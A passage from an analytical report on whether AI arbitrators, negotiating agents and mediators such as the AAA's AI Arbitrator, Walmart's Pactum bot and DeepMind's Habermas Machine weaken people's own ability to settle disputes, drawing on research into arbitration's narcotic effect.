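A counterclaim adds another $2,500 and another round. The AI picks the human arbitrator from the American Arbitration Association's roster, and a party can object on grounds such as bias. That arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft award. According to the association's *AI Arbitrator* page, the parties see and correct the AI's summaries of their case, but never its analysis of the key issues or the draft award.

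It is hard to tell from outside how much the human decides. By choosing the process, both sides consent to the AI making "a preliminary decision", while the association says on its public page that the tool makes no case decisions on its own. Both descriptions can be accurate if arbitrators treat the draft as a starting point and often change it, but if they nearly always sign it, the AI is effectively the arbitrator. The association does not report how often arbitrators change the outcome, which would be the useful statistic.

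The association's claims about speed are also inconsistent. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reported the association's February 2026 claim that the tool could cut a case from 60–75 days to 30–45, which would be a reduction of 40 to 50%. On its own page, the association claims a reduction of 20 to 25%, with cost savings of 35% or more, and attributes these figures to early results. But the tool had not issued its first award as of March 2026, according to *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, so the February figures can't have come from finished cases. The deadlines in the timetable add up to 45 business days, or nine weeks, before anyone checks a summary, so parties could finish in 30 days only by filing well ahead of them.

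Demand is just as uncertain. Bridget McCormack, the association's chief executive, told the *Wall Street Journal* that requests to use the tool had flooded in, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574 (Umberg)* (2026). Quinn Emanuel attributed the absence of awards partly to the need for both sides to agree to use the tool. Both accounts can be true, because a request from one party doesn't start a case. Once a dispute has begun, each side tends to be suspicious of a process the other likes.

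The rules let people accept the AI arbitrator in a contract before any dispute arises, when it is easier to agree. The association expects to extend the tool to consumer and employment cases. If companies wrote it into their standard terms, a customer could accept AI arbitration simply by buying a phone. The number of AI-arbitrated cases could then rise quickly without anyone having chosen the AI over talking the dispute through.

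The losing party has few ways to challenge an award. The human arbitrator can correct clerical and arithmetic errors but cannot reconsider the decision. American courts can set an award aside if, for example, the arbitrator was biased, committed misconduct or exceeded their powers, but they generally can't examine the reasoning, the law professor David Horton told Bloomberg Government. He doubted that even an invented legal citation would be enough. The parties can avoid being bound by agreeing at the start that the award will only be advisory. They can also jointly pause the case for 30 days at any point before the award to try to settle, which the association encourages. The procedure therefore still lets them reach their own agreement, though by then both have paid or prepared for a decision.

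Lawmakers and courts have begun to restrict the use of AI in arbitration. On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed a law that forbids arbitrators to delegate any part of their decision-making to generative AI, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026). The American Arbitration Association had opposed the bill. The law firm Reed Smith concluded from an earlier draft that arbitrations based in California could not use the association's tool. Under the final text, whether they can probably depends on whether a human who can rewrite the AI's draft has still delegated part of the decision. Horton also thinks that a categorical state ban might conflict with federal arbitration law. In Canada, a court set aside an award because the arbitrator had relied too heavily on AI, and Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect such reliance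 when the text contains no obvious errors.

Resistance may fade as people get used to the technology. Arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it significantly more than those who don't, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026). The title overstates the finding, because people who already trusted AI were probably quicker to start using it. Public courts are also testing AI. The Los Angeles County Superior Court is trying out an AI clerk for its judges, and at least nine other states have similar pilots.

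The association's other new product could affect far more disputes than the arbitrator does, because one party can use it without the other's consent. In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association (2026) launched the Resolution Simulator, which takes one party's account of a construction dispute and produces a simulated decision. The association suggests using it to plan a negotiation, so the same AI that comes close to being an arbitrator in the first product is an adviser in this one. A reliable forecast could help people settle, just as a predictable arbitrator could help Joe and Marta. But the two sides may get different forecasts, because each forecast is based on only one side's papers.

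### Delegates at Walmart and in test markets

Companies have gone further than courts in letting software negotiate. The best-documented example is Walmart's system, supplied by Pactum and described in *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (2022), a *Harvard Business Review* article by Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues. Walmart's buyers first set their goals, acceptable trade-offs and limits. The supplier then gets a link to a chatbot that negotiates terms such as payment dates, discounts and notice periods. It might offer a longer contract in return for a lower price. Suppliers can respond when it suits them, and they can refuse and keep their existing terms.

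In the 2021 pilot in Canada, Walmart invited 89 suppliers and hoped to reach a deal with a fifth of them. It closed deals with 64%, in 11 days on average, and saved 1.5% on the spending involved. As the programme spread to other countries, the share of suppliers that reached a deal rose to 68% and the savings rose to 3%. Walmart employees helped write the article, so these figures come from a satisfied customer. Closing a deal is also easier than settling a dispute, because the parties don't start out angry.

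The effect on people's ability to coordinate depends more on what Walmart's bot replaced than on how well it negotiated. Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers, and about a fifth of them had standard contracts that nobody had negotiated, because a buyer's time cost more than a better deal was worth. When the bot bargains with these suppliers, it takes no practice away from Walmart's buyers and gives the suppliers' staff some they never had before. It would start to displace human negotiation if Walmart, or later users such as Maersk and Vodafone, moved it up to the larger contracts on which their junior buyers learn the trade.

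Walmart's AI negotiates with a person, but AI laboratories have also tried having AI negotiate for both sides. In December 2025 Anthropic gave 69 of its employees $100 each for Project Deal, a market in their own second-hand belongings. Claude, the company's AI model, interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Claude agents acting for the employees then posted offers and haggled with each other without checking back with them, and the employees handed over the goods afterwards. The agents made 186 deals worth a little over $4,000 in total.

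Anthropic also ran parallel versions of the market in which some people had a stronger model than others. People with the stronger model got better deals, and those with the weaker one didn't notice. Somebody who haggles badly in person usually gets some hint of it, such as how quickly the other side agrees, but somebody who delegates the haggling to an AI doesn't see that hint. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, people learn only from errors on tasks they do themselves, and in this market they couldn't tell that there had been an error. The participants were volunteers from an AI company, trading with colleagues, so other people might be more suspicious.

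Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, a 2025 simulation, had AI customers buy from AI businesses with no people involved. The best models came close to the ideal allocation when the right businesses were easy to find, but did much worse as the number of options grew. They also tended to accept the first proposal they received, so businesses gained 10 to 30 times as much advantage from replying quickly as from making a good offer. Human shoppers are impatient too, but if AI agents did all the buying and shared this habit, businesses would gain by exploiting it.

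### The Habermas Machine

The most ambitious attempt at AI mediation deals with political disagreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (*Science*, 2024). They named their system after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who held that people can reach legitimate agreement by exchanging reasons under fair conditions.

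A group of about five people gets a question, such as whether Britain should lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately writes a short opinion. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts several statements that the group as a whole might endorse. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts. The system then combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes and shows the group the winning statement.

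How it combines them matters. Suppose draft A would lower the age, draft B would keep it at 18, and draft C would keep it at 18 for now but teach politics earlier and revisit the question in five years. The second model predicts these rankings.

| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | C | B |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 1 | C | A | B |

If only first choices counted, C would come last. The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which compares the drafts in pairs. Three of the five people prefer C to A, and three prefer C to B, so C wins. The method can therefore choose a compromise that few people ranked first.

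The participants then write criticisms of the winning statement. The first model uses the opinions, the statement and the criticisms to draft revisions, which the system ranks in the same way. Criticism gives people in the minority a second chance to shape the text. An analysis of the wording found that successful statements incorporated dissenting views while still respecting the majority.

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators by dividing 439 participants into groups and asking one person in each to mediate, with a bonus for writing statements that the others liked. The others preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. They also rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the process. The results also held in an online citizens' assembly of 200 people representative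 of the British population. Across all the experiments, 5,734 people took part.

A preference of 56% is a modest win over amateurs. A professional mediator would also have done things that the machine can't, such as check facts or keep people on the subject. The groups produced statements, such as one about the voting age, which are much less than agreements. Nobody had to give anything up or keep a promise the following week, whereas Marta has to give up two hours of drumming under her ten o'clock rule.

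The most important feature for crowding out is that the participants never talk to each other. They send their opinions and objections to a language model, which finds wording that both sides can accept. They may still learn something, since a statement that describes their opponents fairly could show them that those opponents are reasonable. The experiments measured what people thought of the statements and how their opinions moved, but not whether they learned anything this way. A withdrawal test, in which participants discuss a new topic without the model, would show whether they did.

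Google DeepMind has since released the code, so others can run the system. The closest town-scale equivalent was a public consultation in early 2025 that Jigsaw, another Google unit, worked on with Bowling Green, Kentucky. Nearly 8,000 residents submitted ideas and voted on each other's, and AI sorted and summarised the results. The AI did less there than in the Habermas Machine, since residents wrote the proposals and found common ground by voting. But the town could hardly have consulted so many people without the software.

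### Clients who bring their own adviser

In Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks*, lawyers said their clients' use of AI had made cases harder to settle. Clients arrive with unrealistic expectations of what their claims are worth and with case law that is wrong or irrelevant, and they second-guess their lawyers more often.

Standard bargaining theory shows how an adviser can do this without anyone becoming less skilled or less willing to compromise. Suppose a builder sues a homeowner for $100,000, and going to court would cost each of them $10,000. If both think the builder has a 50% chance of winning, the builder expects to net $40,000 from a trial and should accept any settlement above that. The homeowner expects to lose $60,000, including costs, and should pay anything up to that. Both do better by settling within this $20,000 range.

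Now the builder's chatbot, having heard only the builder's side, puts the chance at 80%. The builder won't take less than $70,000, the homeowner still won't pay more than $60,000, and no settlement exists that both would accept. In general, if *b* and *h* are the chances of the builder winning as the builder and the homeowner see them, they can settle only if

(*b* − *h*) × 100,000 ≤ 20,000.

For them to settle, their estimates can differ by at most 20 percentage points. If AI halved the cost of going to court to $5,000 each, the limit would fall to 10 points. An AI that saves people money on lawyers could therefore lead them to go to court more often, even if its forecasts were no more biased than theirs.

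An accurate forecaster that both sides trusted would instead bring their estimates closer together. This is the hope behind the Resolution Simulator, and it might well work for the builder and homeowner if they agreed on the facts they entered. The danger arises when each consults an adviser privately.

The lawyers' testimony should carry somewhat less weight because they have an interest in being their clients' only adviser, they remember the difficult clients, and they have no settlement rates to support their complaint. Some of the clients who second-guess their lawyers may also be right. Even a confirmed fall in settlements would not amount to crowding out, because these clients do worse while they have the AI. If they lost it and their expectations returned to normal, they might settle as readily as before. A withdrawal test could distinguish this harm from a loss of skill.

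### Are AI agents cooperative?

The fear of crowding out assumes that the AI is good at cooperating. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six language models from 2024 and 2025, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. The models played four social dilemmas against each other, with instructions to maximise their own points. In one, the prisoner's dilemma, each player got 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 3 and the other player got 0. The other games were a public goods game like the residents' association, a trust game in which one player invests and the other can keep the proceeds, and a pricing game in which each player gains by slightly undercutting the other.

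In single-round games with no added arrangements, the models nearly always defected, except for the oldest, GPT-4o, which cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Tewolde and colleagues then added four arrangements that can make cooperation worthwhile even for selfish players.

Under repetition, the same players met again with a probability of 0.8 after each round. The formula for the shadow of the future gives an average of four more rounds. If one defection ends cooperation for good, a defector in the prisoner's dilemma gains 1 point now and loses an average of 4 later. Under reputation, players changed partners every round but could see their new partner's record. Under mediation, players could hand their move to a third party with a published plan, such as "cooperate if both players delegate, otherwise defect". A player gains nothing by not delegating against such a plan.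 Because this "mediator" makes the moves itself, this report would call it a shared delegate. Under contracts, players agreed on transfers of points that depended on their moves. If each defector has to give the other player 2 points, a lone defector gets 1 point instead of 3, and cooperation becomes the better choice whatever the other player does. The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use.

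The table shows the models' average score, where 0% is what they earn if all defect and 100% is what they earn if all cooperate. The last column shows this score after a simulation in which users kept switching to whichever models earned the most.

| Arrangement | Mixed group of models | After users switch to the best earners |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with partners' partners' records | 23% | Not tested |
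| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | Not tested |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

In theory, cooperation is stable under each of these arrangements, and simple strategies can sustain it. The gap between 23% and 80% therefore comes from how the models responded to the arrangements. Reputation, which neighbours and small towns rely on heavily, worked worst. The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. Tewolde and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment on people, who tended to give more when kindness was passed along than when it was directly repaid. The comparison is loose because the people played a different game.

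The models' written reasoning was about self-interest and strategy, and almost never about fairness or social norms. This is expected, because they were told to maximise their points, and defecting does that in a prisoner's dilemma played once. The results apply fairly well to a delegate that Joe has told to get him the best deal, but poorly to a mediator whose job is to help both neighbours. Newer models may also behave differently.

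Still, the agents in the experiment cooperated when their circumstances made it worthwhile, and most reliably when an outside party would carry out the plan or enforce the payments. This counts against the idea that a highly cooperative AI's good nature makes human effort unnecessary. Walmart's bot relies on contract law to back its agreements. If Joe's and Marta's assistants agree on ten o'clock, that agreement depends on the two neighbours meeting again, or on a residents' association or tribunal that somebody has kept going.

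## Do people settle less well when an arbitrator or mediator stands by?

In 1963 the US Labor Secretary, Willard Wirtz, warned that unions and employers would turn to arbitration as an "easy and habit forming release" from the duty to bargain seriously. Bolton and Katok (1998), in *Reinterpreting Arbitration's Narcotic Effect*, treat this remark as the classic statement of the narcotic effect. The public had lost patience with labour disputes. According to TIME's *labor an angry public*, Wirtz told the National Academy of Arbitrators that voters might demand compulsory arbitration if the disputes went on, although unions and employers opposed it and he didn't much like it himself.

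His warning was about interest arbitration, in which an arbitrator sets the terms of a new contract, such as next year's wages, when the two sides can't agree. About twenty American public-sector jurisdictions came to use it for police and firefighters, whose strikes would endanger people. There are now decades of records of people bargaining while a third party waits to decide for them, though none yet with an AI as the arbitrator.

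Critics of arbitration feared two effects. In the chilling effect, bargainers hold back concessions, as Joe and Marta would if their arbitrator split the difference. In the narcotic effect, using arbitration once makes people more likely to need it the next time. The narcotic effect is closer to crowding out, because a dependence that builds up over the years could remain after the arbitrator is gone.

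### What arbitrators reward

In *The Impact of Compulsory Arbitration on Bargaining Behavior* (2005), Kritikos tested for chilling with human arbitrators. He had 150 pairs of German students divide about €13 by alternating offers. Each offer from the third on shrank the money by about 4% of the original sum. In 50 pairs, both students got nothing if talks broke down. In another 50, either could call in a graduate student, who read the offers and could impose any division. The last 50 had final-offer arbitration, in which the graduate student had to choose one side's last offer. Carl Stevens had proposed this rule in 1966 as a cure for chilling, because an extreme offer is likely to lose.

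Without an arbitrator, 8% of the pairs failed to agree. With a free arbitrator, 34% failed. With final-offer arbitration, 14% failed, which was not significantly more than without an arbitrator.

The awards explain why. When a student with high demands faced a more moderate one, arbitrators who were free to choose any split gave the demanding student more than half in 11 of 12 cases, and 58% on average before costs. When both students made high demands, they got roughly equal shares. So a student who expected the arbitrator to step in had good reason to start with high demands. Arbitrators who had to pick one side's final offer always picked the one closer to an equal split, which rewarded moderation.

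These arbitrators decided only 24 cases, and they were untrained students paid a flat fee, so professionals may behave differently. Bolton and Katok cite substantial field evidence that real arbitrators don't simply split the difference, and they call the benefits of final-offer arbitration outside the laboratory debatable. Historians have also long disagreed over how much damage chilling can do. The controversy started with Knut Borchardt's argument, recounted by Kritikos, that unions in Weimar Germany demanded excessive wages because they expected arbitrators to grant them half. Borchardt concluded that the resulting wages deepened the Depression and so helped the Nazis win votes.

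Final-offer arbitration can also create a different kind of reliance. Ashenfelter and Dahl (2003), in *Strategic Bargaining Behavior, Self-Serving Biases, and the Role of Expert Agents*, found that the parties slowly came to hire outside agents in nearly every case, mainly to sway the decision. They describe this as a non-cooperative equilibrium, meaning that neither side would gain by being the only one to give up its agent. This can happen without anyone losing a skill or forming a habit, because each side hires an agent in response to the other side having one.

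### Twelve rounds with the same partner

Kritikos's students bargained only once, so they had no time to become dependent. Bolton and Katok had students at Penn State University bargain anonymously with the same partner for twelve rounds, though the students didn't know how many rounds there would be. In each round, the pair divided 100 chips worth 24 cents each, and at the end a lottery chose one round to be paid in cash.

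In the first stage of each round, both students proposed a division at the same time, and if the proposals matched, they had a deal. If not, each saw the other's proposal and either accepted it or kept their own. If only one accepted, the proposal they accepted took effect. If both accepted, a coin toss decided between the proposals. If neither accepted, they were in dispute. For 25 pairs, a dispute left both students with nothing. For another 25, a computerised arbitrator resolved disputes by giving each student the same award, which averaged 45 chips and never exceeded 50. An equal split was therefore always at least as good as arbitration, and usually better.

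Suppose both students demand 60 chips, which puts them about as far apart as the pairs were at the start. The second stage then has these payoffs.

| | Both accept | One accepts, the other maintains | Both maintain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arbitrator | 50 each on average | 40 for the one who accepts, 60 for the other | 0 each |
| Arbitrator | 50 each on average | 40 for the one who accepts, 60 for the other | 45 each on average |

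Without the arbitrator, this is a game of chicken. A student who expects the other to hold firm does better to give way and get 40 chips instead of none. With the arbitrator, holding firm earns more whatever the other does (45 against 40, or 60 against 50), which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. A student has reason to give way again only when the demands are modest. If both ask for 52, accepting brings 48, more than the arbitrator awards on average.

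The pairs behaved roughly as this would predict.

| | Disputes in rounds 1–6 | Disputes in rounds 7–12 | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arbitrator | 18.0% | 6.7% | 63% |
| Arbitrator | 36.7% | 22.0% | 40% |

Both groups learned to settle. Bolton and Katok argue that the group with an arbitrator learned more slowly, and they redefine the narcotic effect as this delay. Their argument is open to doubt because, in the raw figures, the arbitrated group's dispute rate fell by more percentage points (14.7 against 11.3), though it also started higher.

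Bolton and Katok estimated how a pair's past disputes and settlements affected its chance of another dispute. In their simplest estimate, each past dispute lowered that chance by about 16 percentage points without an arbitrator and by about 10 points with one. This difference was statistically significant under two of the three methods they used. Past settlements made almost no difference in either group.

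In both groups, the students' proposals began about 20 chips apart. After a dispute, pairs without an arbitrator narrowed the gap by about 9 chips, while pairs with one narrowed it by only about 2. When the gap was the same size, students with an arbitrator were also more likely to stick to their own proposal. They had no reason to hold back concessions in the hope of a better award, because the computer's awards ignored their offers, but they lost less from an impasse. This fits the idea that people learn to cooperate from their failures. The arbitrator did not prevent students from failing to agree, but it reduced their losses so much that they had little to learn from.

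However, part of this pattern may be a statistical artefact. The method compares each pair with itself, and a pair with only one dispute in twelve rounds had none after it, so disputes can appear to prevent further disputes even if they occur at random. This bias may differ in size between the two groups, which makes the difference between them less certain too. The bias doesn't affect the overall fall in disputes, which is clear from the raw rates.

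### Introducing the arbitrator halfway

In four further versions, with 106 new pairs, students bargained alone for six rounds before an arbitrator arrived. The versions differed in the awards.

| Average award to each student | Disputes before the arbitrator | Disputes with the arbitrator |
|---|---|---|
| 40 and 40 | 11.7% | 22.2% |
| 45 and 45 | 20.4% | 39.5% |
| 50 and 50, with wide variation | 12.8% | 43.6% |
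| 65 and 35, with wide variation | 14.1% | 67.3% |

Disputes rose every time, at a stage when they were falling among pairs who never had an arbitrator. The increase was smallest where arbitration was most expensive for the students. Bolton and Katok again found slower learning under arbitration in three of the versions, but the estimates for the biased arbitrator, who favoured one side, were inconclusive.

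Six rounds of practice also did little to help the students settle once an arbitrator was introduced. When the arbitrator's average award was 45, experienced pairs had disputes about as often as beginners with a similar arbitrator. Bolton and Katok infer that what the students learned depended on the context. People who know how to settle when failure has serious consequences may have to learn again when those consequences become milder.

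The same might happen when an arbitrator is taken away, but no version of the experiment tested this, so its evidence is of slower learning, not of lasting loss. It would be easy to test by having pairs bargain with an arbitrator for six rounds and then without one for six more. If their dispute rate in the last six rounds was close to 6.7%, the arbitrator would have done no lasting harm. If it was close to 18.0%, they would be bargaining like beginners despite six rounds of experience. An even higher rate would suggest that they had learned something harmful from arbitration, such as a habit of holding firm.

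### Habit or a quarrelsome pair?

Outside the laboratory, the argument about the narcotic effect began with police and firefighters in New York State. Thomas Kochan and Jean Baderschneider followed their contract talks under the Taylor Law, which took effect in 1967 and banned public employees from striking. Over the first five rounds of bargaining, the share of talks that reached an impasse rose from 41% to 47%, 59%, 61% and 65%. The rise may reflect a growing dependence on outside help, though mostly on help that the two sides were free to reject. Until binding arbitration arrived in 1974, the law offered only mediation and fact-finding, in which a neutral outsider studies the dispute and recommends terms.

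An increase in impasses can have many causes, so researchers looked for a more specific sign of habit by checking whether a city and union that used the procedure in one round were more likely to use it in the next. This test can be misleading. Suppose that among 100 pairs of negotiators, 50 are quarrelsome and reach an impasse 80% of the time, and 50 are easygoing and reach one 20% of the time, regardless of what happened in earlier rounds. In the first round, 40 quarrelsome and 10 easygoing pairs reach an impasse. In the second, 34 of those 50 pairs (68%) reach another, compared with 16 of the 50 pairs (32%) that settled in the first. An impasse appears to double the risk of another, even though no pair has formed a habit.

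Butler and Ehrenberg (1981), in *Estimating the Narcotic Effect of Public Sector Impasse Procedures*, reanalysed the New York records with methods designed to remove stable differences of this kind. They found a narcotic effect in the early years, when an impasse made the next one more likely, and the reverse in later years. They suggested that negotiators had grown disappointed with the awards or that the novelty had worn off.

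Kochan and Baderschneider objected that these methods ignored the cases that mattered most. Buffalo, for example, went to impasse in every round. Because its behaviour never changed, comparing Buffalo with itself can't show whether it was addicted or had always been quarrelsome, so the calculation leaves it out. The result also depended on which cases were included. Among the cities that Butler and Ehrenberg kept for the later rounds, 23 pairs had two impasses followed by a settlement and only 7 had a settlement followed by two impasses. When Kochan and Baderschneider restored the omitted cases, the numbers were 11 and 10.

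The bias in Bolton and Katok's estimates is worse in short histories. If a pair had exactly one impasse in three rounds, any round after it must have been a settlement, even if a coin toss decided every outcome. Butler and Ehrenberg got the same reversal from a second, more complicated method that can avoid this problem. But their disagreement with Kochan and Baderschneider was partly about what to call a narcotic effect. Kochan and Baderschneider used the term for heavy or repeated use of a procedure, whatever the reason, while Butler and Ehrenberg meant only the part that past use had caused. Use in Buffalo was clearly heavy or repeated, but nobody could tell whether past use had caused any of it.

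### Longer records

Later studies were also inconclusive. *Is arbitration habit forming?* (Champlin, Bognanno and Schumann) found that past arbitration made further arbitration less likely in Minnesota's public sector between 1973 and 1980. By contrast, *An Empirical Study of Dispute Resolution Under an Arbitration System* (Neelin) examined 35 years of British Columbia teachers' contracts and found strong signs of dependence on arbitration. *Is Arbitration Addictive?* (Currie and Farber, 1992) found only weak signs among the same province's teachers, and none in a laboratory experiment. Currie and Farber concluded that merely using arbitration does not create dependence, whether by making the procedure more familiar or by changing how bargainers see each other.

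Dispute rates can change sharply for reasons other than arbitration, as they did among those teachers. Only about 3% of their negotiations ended in a dispute in 1971, but more than 60% did in 1972, a faster change than habits usually produce. Bolton and Katok trace it to a formula that tied teachers' raises to private-sector wages. Both sides accepted the formula in 1971, so they had little left to argue about. The school trustees then decided it had been too generous and refused to use it again. Arbitration was available in both years, but in 1972 the two sides no longer had a shared rule for reaching agreement.

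The best evidence for a narcotic effect comes from Ontario. In *Interest Arbitration and the Narcotic Effect*, Campolieti and Riddell studied police, firefighter and hospital contracts from 1981 to 2012, which gave them much longer bargaining histories than earlier researchers had. Their model accounted for differences between bargaining pairs and for how each pair's record began. They found that past arbitration made further arbitration more likely in all three sectors, though some sectors used it far more often than others.

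New York's long-run record looks quite different. *The Long-Haul Effects of Interest Arbitration* (Kochan, Lipsky and colleagues, 2009) compared the first three years of arbitration there with the years 1995 to 2007.

| | 1974–1976 | 1995–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Police talks that reached an impasse | 74% | 40% |
| Firefighter talks that reached an impasse | 57% | 28% |
| Police contracts set by an award | 31% | 9% |
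| Firefighter contracts set by an award | 26% | 7% |

The later percentages are approximate because no agency counted how many contracts were up for negotiation, so Kochan and colleagues had to estimate. A flood also destroyed the state's records for the years in between. Still, a fall this large suggests that the state as a whole did not become addicted to arbitration. Buffalo remained an exception and went to arbitration almost every time. Kochan and colleagues noticed that heavy use of arbitration tended to occur alongside financial distress.

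The Ontario and New York records are compatible. In Ontario, pairs that had used arbitration were more likely to use it again than they otherwise would have been. In New York, use fell across the state. Using arbitration can make a pair slightly more likely to use it again even while overall use falls, if something else discourages arbitration more strongly. In New York, that may have been delay, since the process came to take much longer.

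Bolton and Katok raise a deeper problem with all these comparisons. Research on strikes in American manufacturing had found that experienced negotiators have fewer strikes even without arbitration, because they learn each other's ways. So even if disputes fall under arbitration, they might have fallen faster without it. To find out, researchers would need to compare these negotiators with similar ones who never had an arbitrator.

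Places without any procedures are a poor substitute for that comparison, but they are a reminder of what help can prevent. *The Impact of Collective Bargaining Legislation on Disputes* reports that the American public sector lost the most working days to strikes in jurisdictions with no explicit framework for bargaining or resolving disputes, which suggests that people who have to manage on their own don't necessarily become good at it.

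### Free arbitration and tired bargainers

Dickinson, McEvoy and Bruner (2021), in *The impact of sleep restriction on interpersonal conflict resolution*, studied who becomes dependent on arbitration. They randomly assigned young adults to try to sleep either five to six or eight to nine hours a night for a week, and checked with wrist trackers. The 233 who finished then bargained over a sum of money, each with the same partner for ten rounds. In the first five rounds, both got nothing if they failed to agree. In the last five, free final-offer arbitration was available.

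Disputes were 15 percentage points more common with arbitration. Pairs that had already had more disputes tended to have fewer new ones without arbitration, but more with it. Each sleep-deprived person in the pair roughly doubled this dependence on past disputes. Dickinson and colleagues suggest that tired people put less effort into finding a deal, or fall back on whatever the pair did before. People might therefore rely on an arbitrator because they are tired, even if their bargaining skills are intact.

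This is a stronger form of dependence than Bolton and Katok found, since their pairs still learned from disputes with an arbitrator present. Cost may explain some of the difference, because a dispute before Bolton and Katok's arbitrator cost the pair about a tenth of the chips, while Dickinson and colleagues' arbitration was free. The two teams also analysed their data differently. Dickinson and colleagues adjusted for several traits, such as how generous the bargainers were, but did not compare each pair only with itself, so some of the apparent habit may come from pairs that were quarrelsome from the start. But those pairs should also have stood out in the first five rounds, and they didn't. Everyone in Dickinson and colleagues' experiment had the rounds without arbitration first, so it can't show what happens when arbitration ends.

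Dependence also varies with the design of the procedure. In an earlier experiment, Dickinson found that both ordinary and final-offer arbitration made bargainers more likely to use arbitration again. He compared them with double-offer arbitration, in which each side submits a main offer and a fallback offer after talks fail, and the arbitrator judges the two pairs of offers by a fixed formula. In theory, each side does best to move its fallback offer towards what it expects the arbitrator to favour. If the fallback offers meet, the sides settle without an award.

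Disputes were about as common under the procedure as under ordinary arbitration, but using it did not make people more likely to use it again, possibly because the two sides still have to work out an acceptable compromise themselves after talks fail. If so, an arbitrator could let people practice negotiating by asking for one more serious attempt before deciding, although a single laboratory result is weak evidence for that.

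Adding mediation to arbitration does not guarantee that parties will depend less on the arbitrator. In *Does Mediation-Arbitration Reduce Arbitration Rates?*, Campolieti and Riddell (2020) studied a change in Ontario that introduced mediation-arbitration, in which a neutral person first tries to mediate and then decides whatever remains. They found that firefighters' use of arbitration rose relative to that of the police. The combined procedure may be more attractive to enter, and parties who enter it are already in front of the person who can decide.

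### When the mediator goes home

A mediator may lead people to agree to something they can't keep up alone. In *Agreement without peace?*, Beardsley (2008) studied this in international crises between 1918 and 2001. He argues that a mediator helps the two sides find a deal that suits both at the time, but may also create artificial incentives to accept it. As the mediator's influence fades and the sides' demands change, the agreement can be less durable than one they would have reached alone. In *The mediation dilemma*, he adds that warring parties may formally accept concessions they can't sustain, so mediation reduces hostilities but often leaves a fragile peace.

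Suppose two countries are fighting over a valley, and a powerful mediator promises aid to both if they share it. Each accepts because half the valley plus the aid is worth more than continuing to fight. When the aid ends five years later, one country may prefer war to keeping half the valley. Had they negotiated alone, they might have taken longer, but any deal would have had to be better for both than fighting, even without aid.

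The main objection is that mediators take the hardest cases. For example, if 60 of 100 conflicts are easier and 40 are harder, mediators might go only to the harder ones.

| Conflicts | Agreements reached | Agreements that last | Agreements that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 easier, no mediator | 50 | 40 | 20% |
| 40 harder, with a mediator | 30 | 12 | 60% |

Mediated agreements fail three times as often as unmediated ones. But if the harder conflicts would have produced no agreement without help, the mediators added 12 lasting agreements and weakened none. The composition trap that arose earlier with difficult neighbours also applies to difficult wars.

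Beardsley's finding that mediation succeeds early and fails later is partial evidence against this objection, because mediation should look bad from the start if mediators only took on hopeless cases. But the imaginary mediators above also succeed at first, by getting fragile agreements where there would have been none. Governments don't assign mediators at random, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

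The kind of mediation should matter as well. Beardsley notes that it ranges from hosting talks to changing what each side stands to gain or lose. His argument about artificial incentives applies mainly to the second kind. An AI that only helps Joe and Marta word a ten o'clock rule provides no incentive that could later be withdrawn, unlike one that offers them a rent discount for keeping it.

Milder forms of help can still backfire when a binding decision will follow if the two sides fail to agree. Dickinson and Hunnicutt, in *Nonbinding Recommendations*, point out that a suggested settlement gives both sides an obvious outcome to agree on, which should help them settle. But it also tells them roughly what to expect if they don't, so people who dislike uncertainty have less reason to avoid failure. Other help may do little. Cramton, Gunderson and Tracy (1999), in *The Effect of Collective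 Bargaining Legislation on Strikes and Wages*, found that Canada's conciliation policies had largely failed to reduce the cost of private-sector strikes between 1967 and 1993.

Beardsley's evidence also concerns how long particular agreements last, while crowding out would mean that countries handled their next crisis worse because a mediator had helped with the last one. The two could be connected through what happens when an agreement starts to break down. HD Centre's *It ain't over 'til it's over* describes a common criticism of mediators, that they get a deal and leave others to carry it out until it starts to fail and needs new mediation. If the mediator returns each time, the two sides may keep their peace for decades without ever having to repair it themselves.

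## What happens to cooperation when the helper is taken away?

Bolton and Katok introduced an arbitrator halfway through their bargaining game but never took one away. Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) tested both adding and removing a machine helper in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*. They had pairs of people drive robot cars towards each other along a single-lane road, and for some pairs they switched automatic steering on or off after five rounds.

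### Who pulls over?

The 300 participants, who lived in the United States, drove palm-sized cars over the internet, watching the road through a camera on the car. Each person faced the same partner for ten rounds, with the two cars starting at opposite ends of the road. Each driver's bonus started at $1.50 every round and fell to zero over 30 seconds, so drivers earned more by reaching the far end sooner. A driver who pulled off the road to let the other pass lost three quarters of their speed. If the cars crashed, neither driver earned anything that round.

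This is a game of chicken, in which the drivers can do well by taking turns giving way. A driver earns *b* by going straight through and loses *c* by pulling over. Some pairs had autosteering, which swerved both cars at the last moment if neither driver had done so. That swerve results in a loss of *c\**. Suppose *b* is 10, *c* is 3 and *c\** is 2.

| What you do | Other driver goes straight | Other driver pulls over |
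|---|---|---|
| Go straight without autosteering | 0 | 10 |
| Go straight with autosteering | 8 | 10 |
| Pull over yourself | 7 | 7 |

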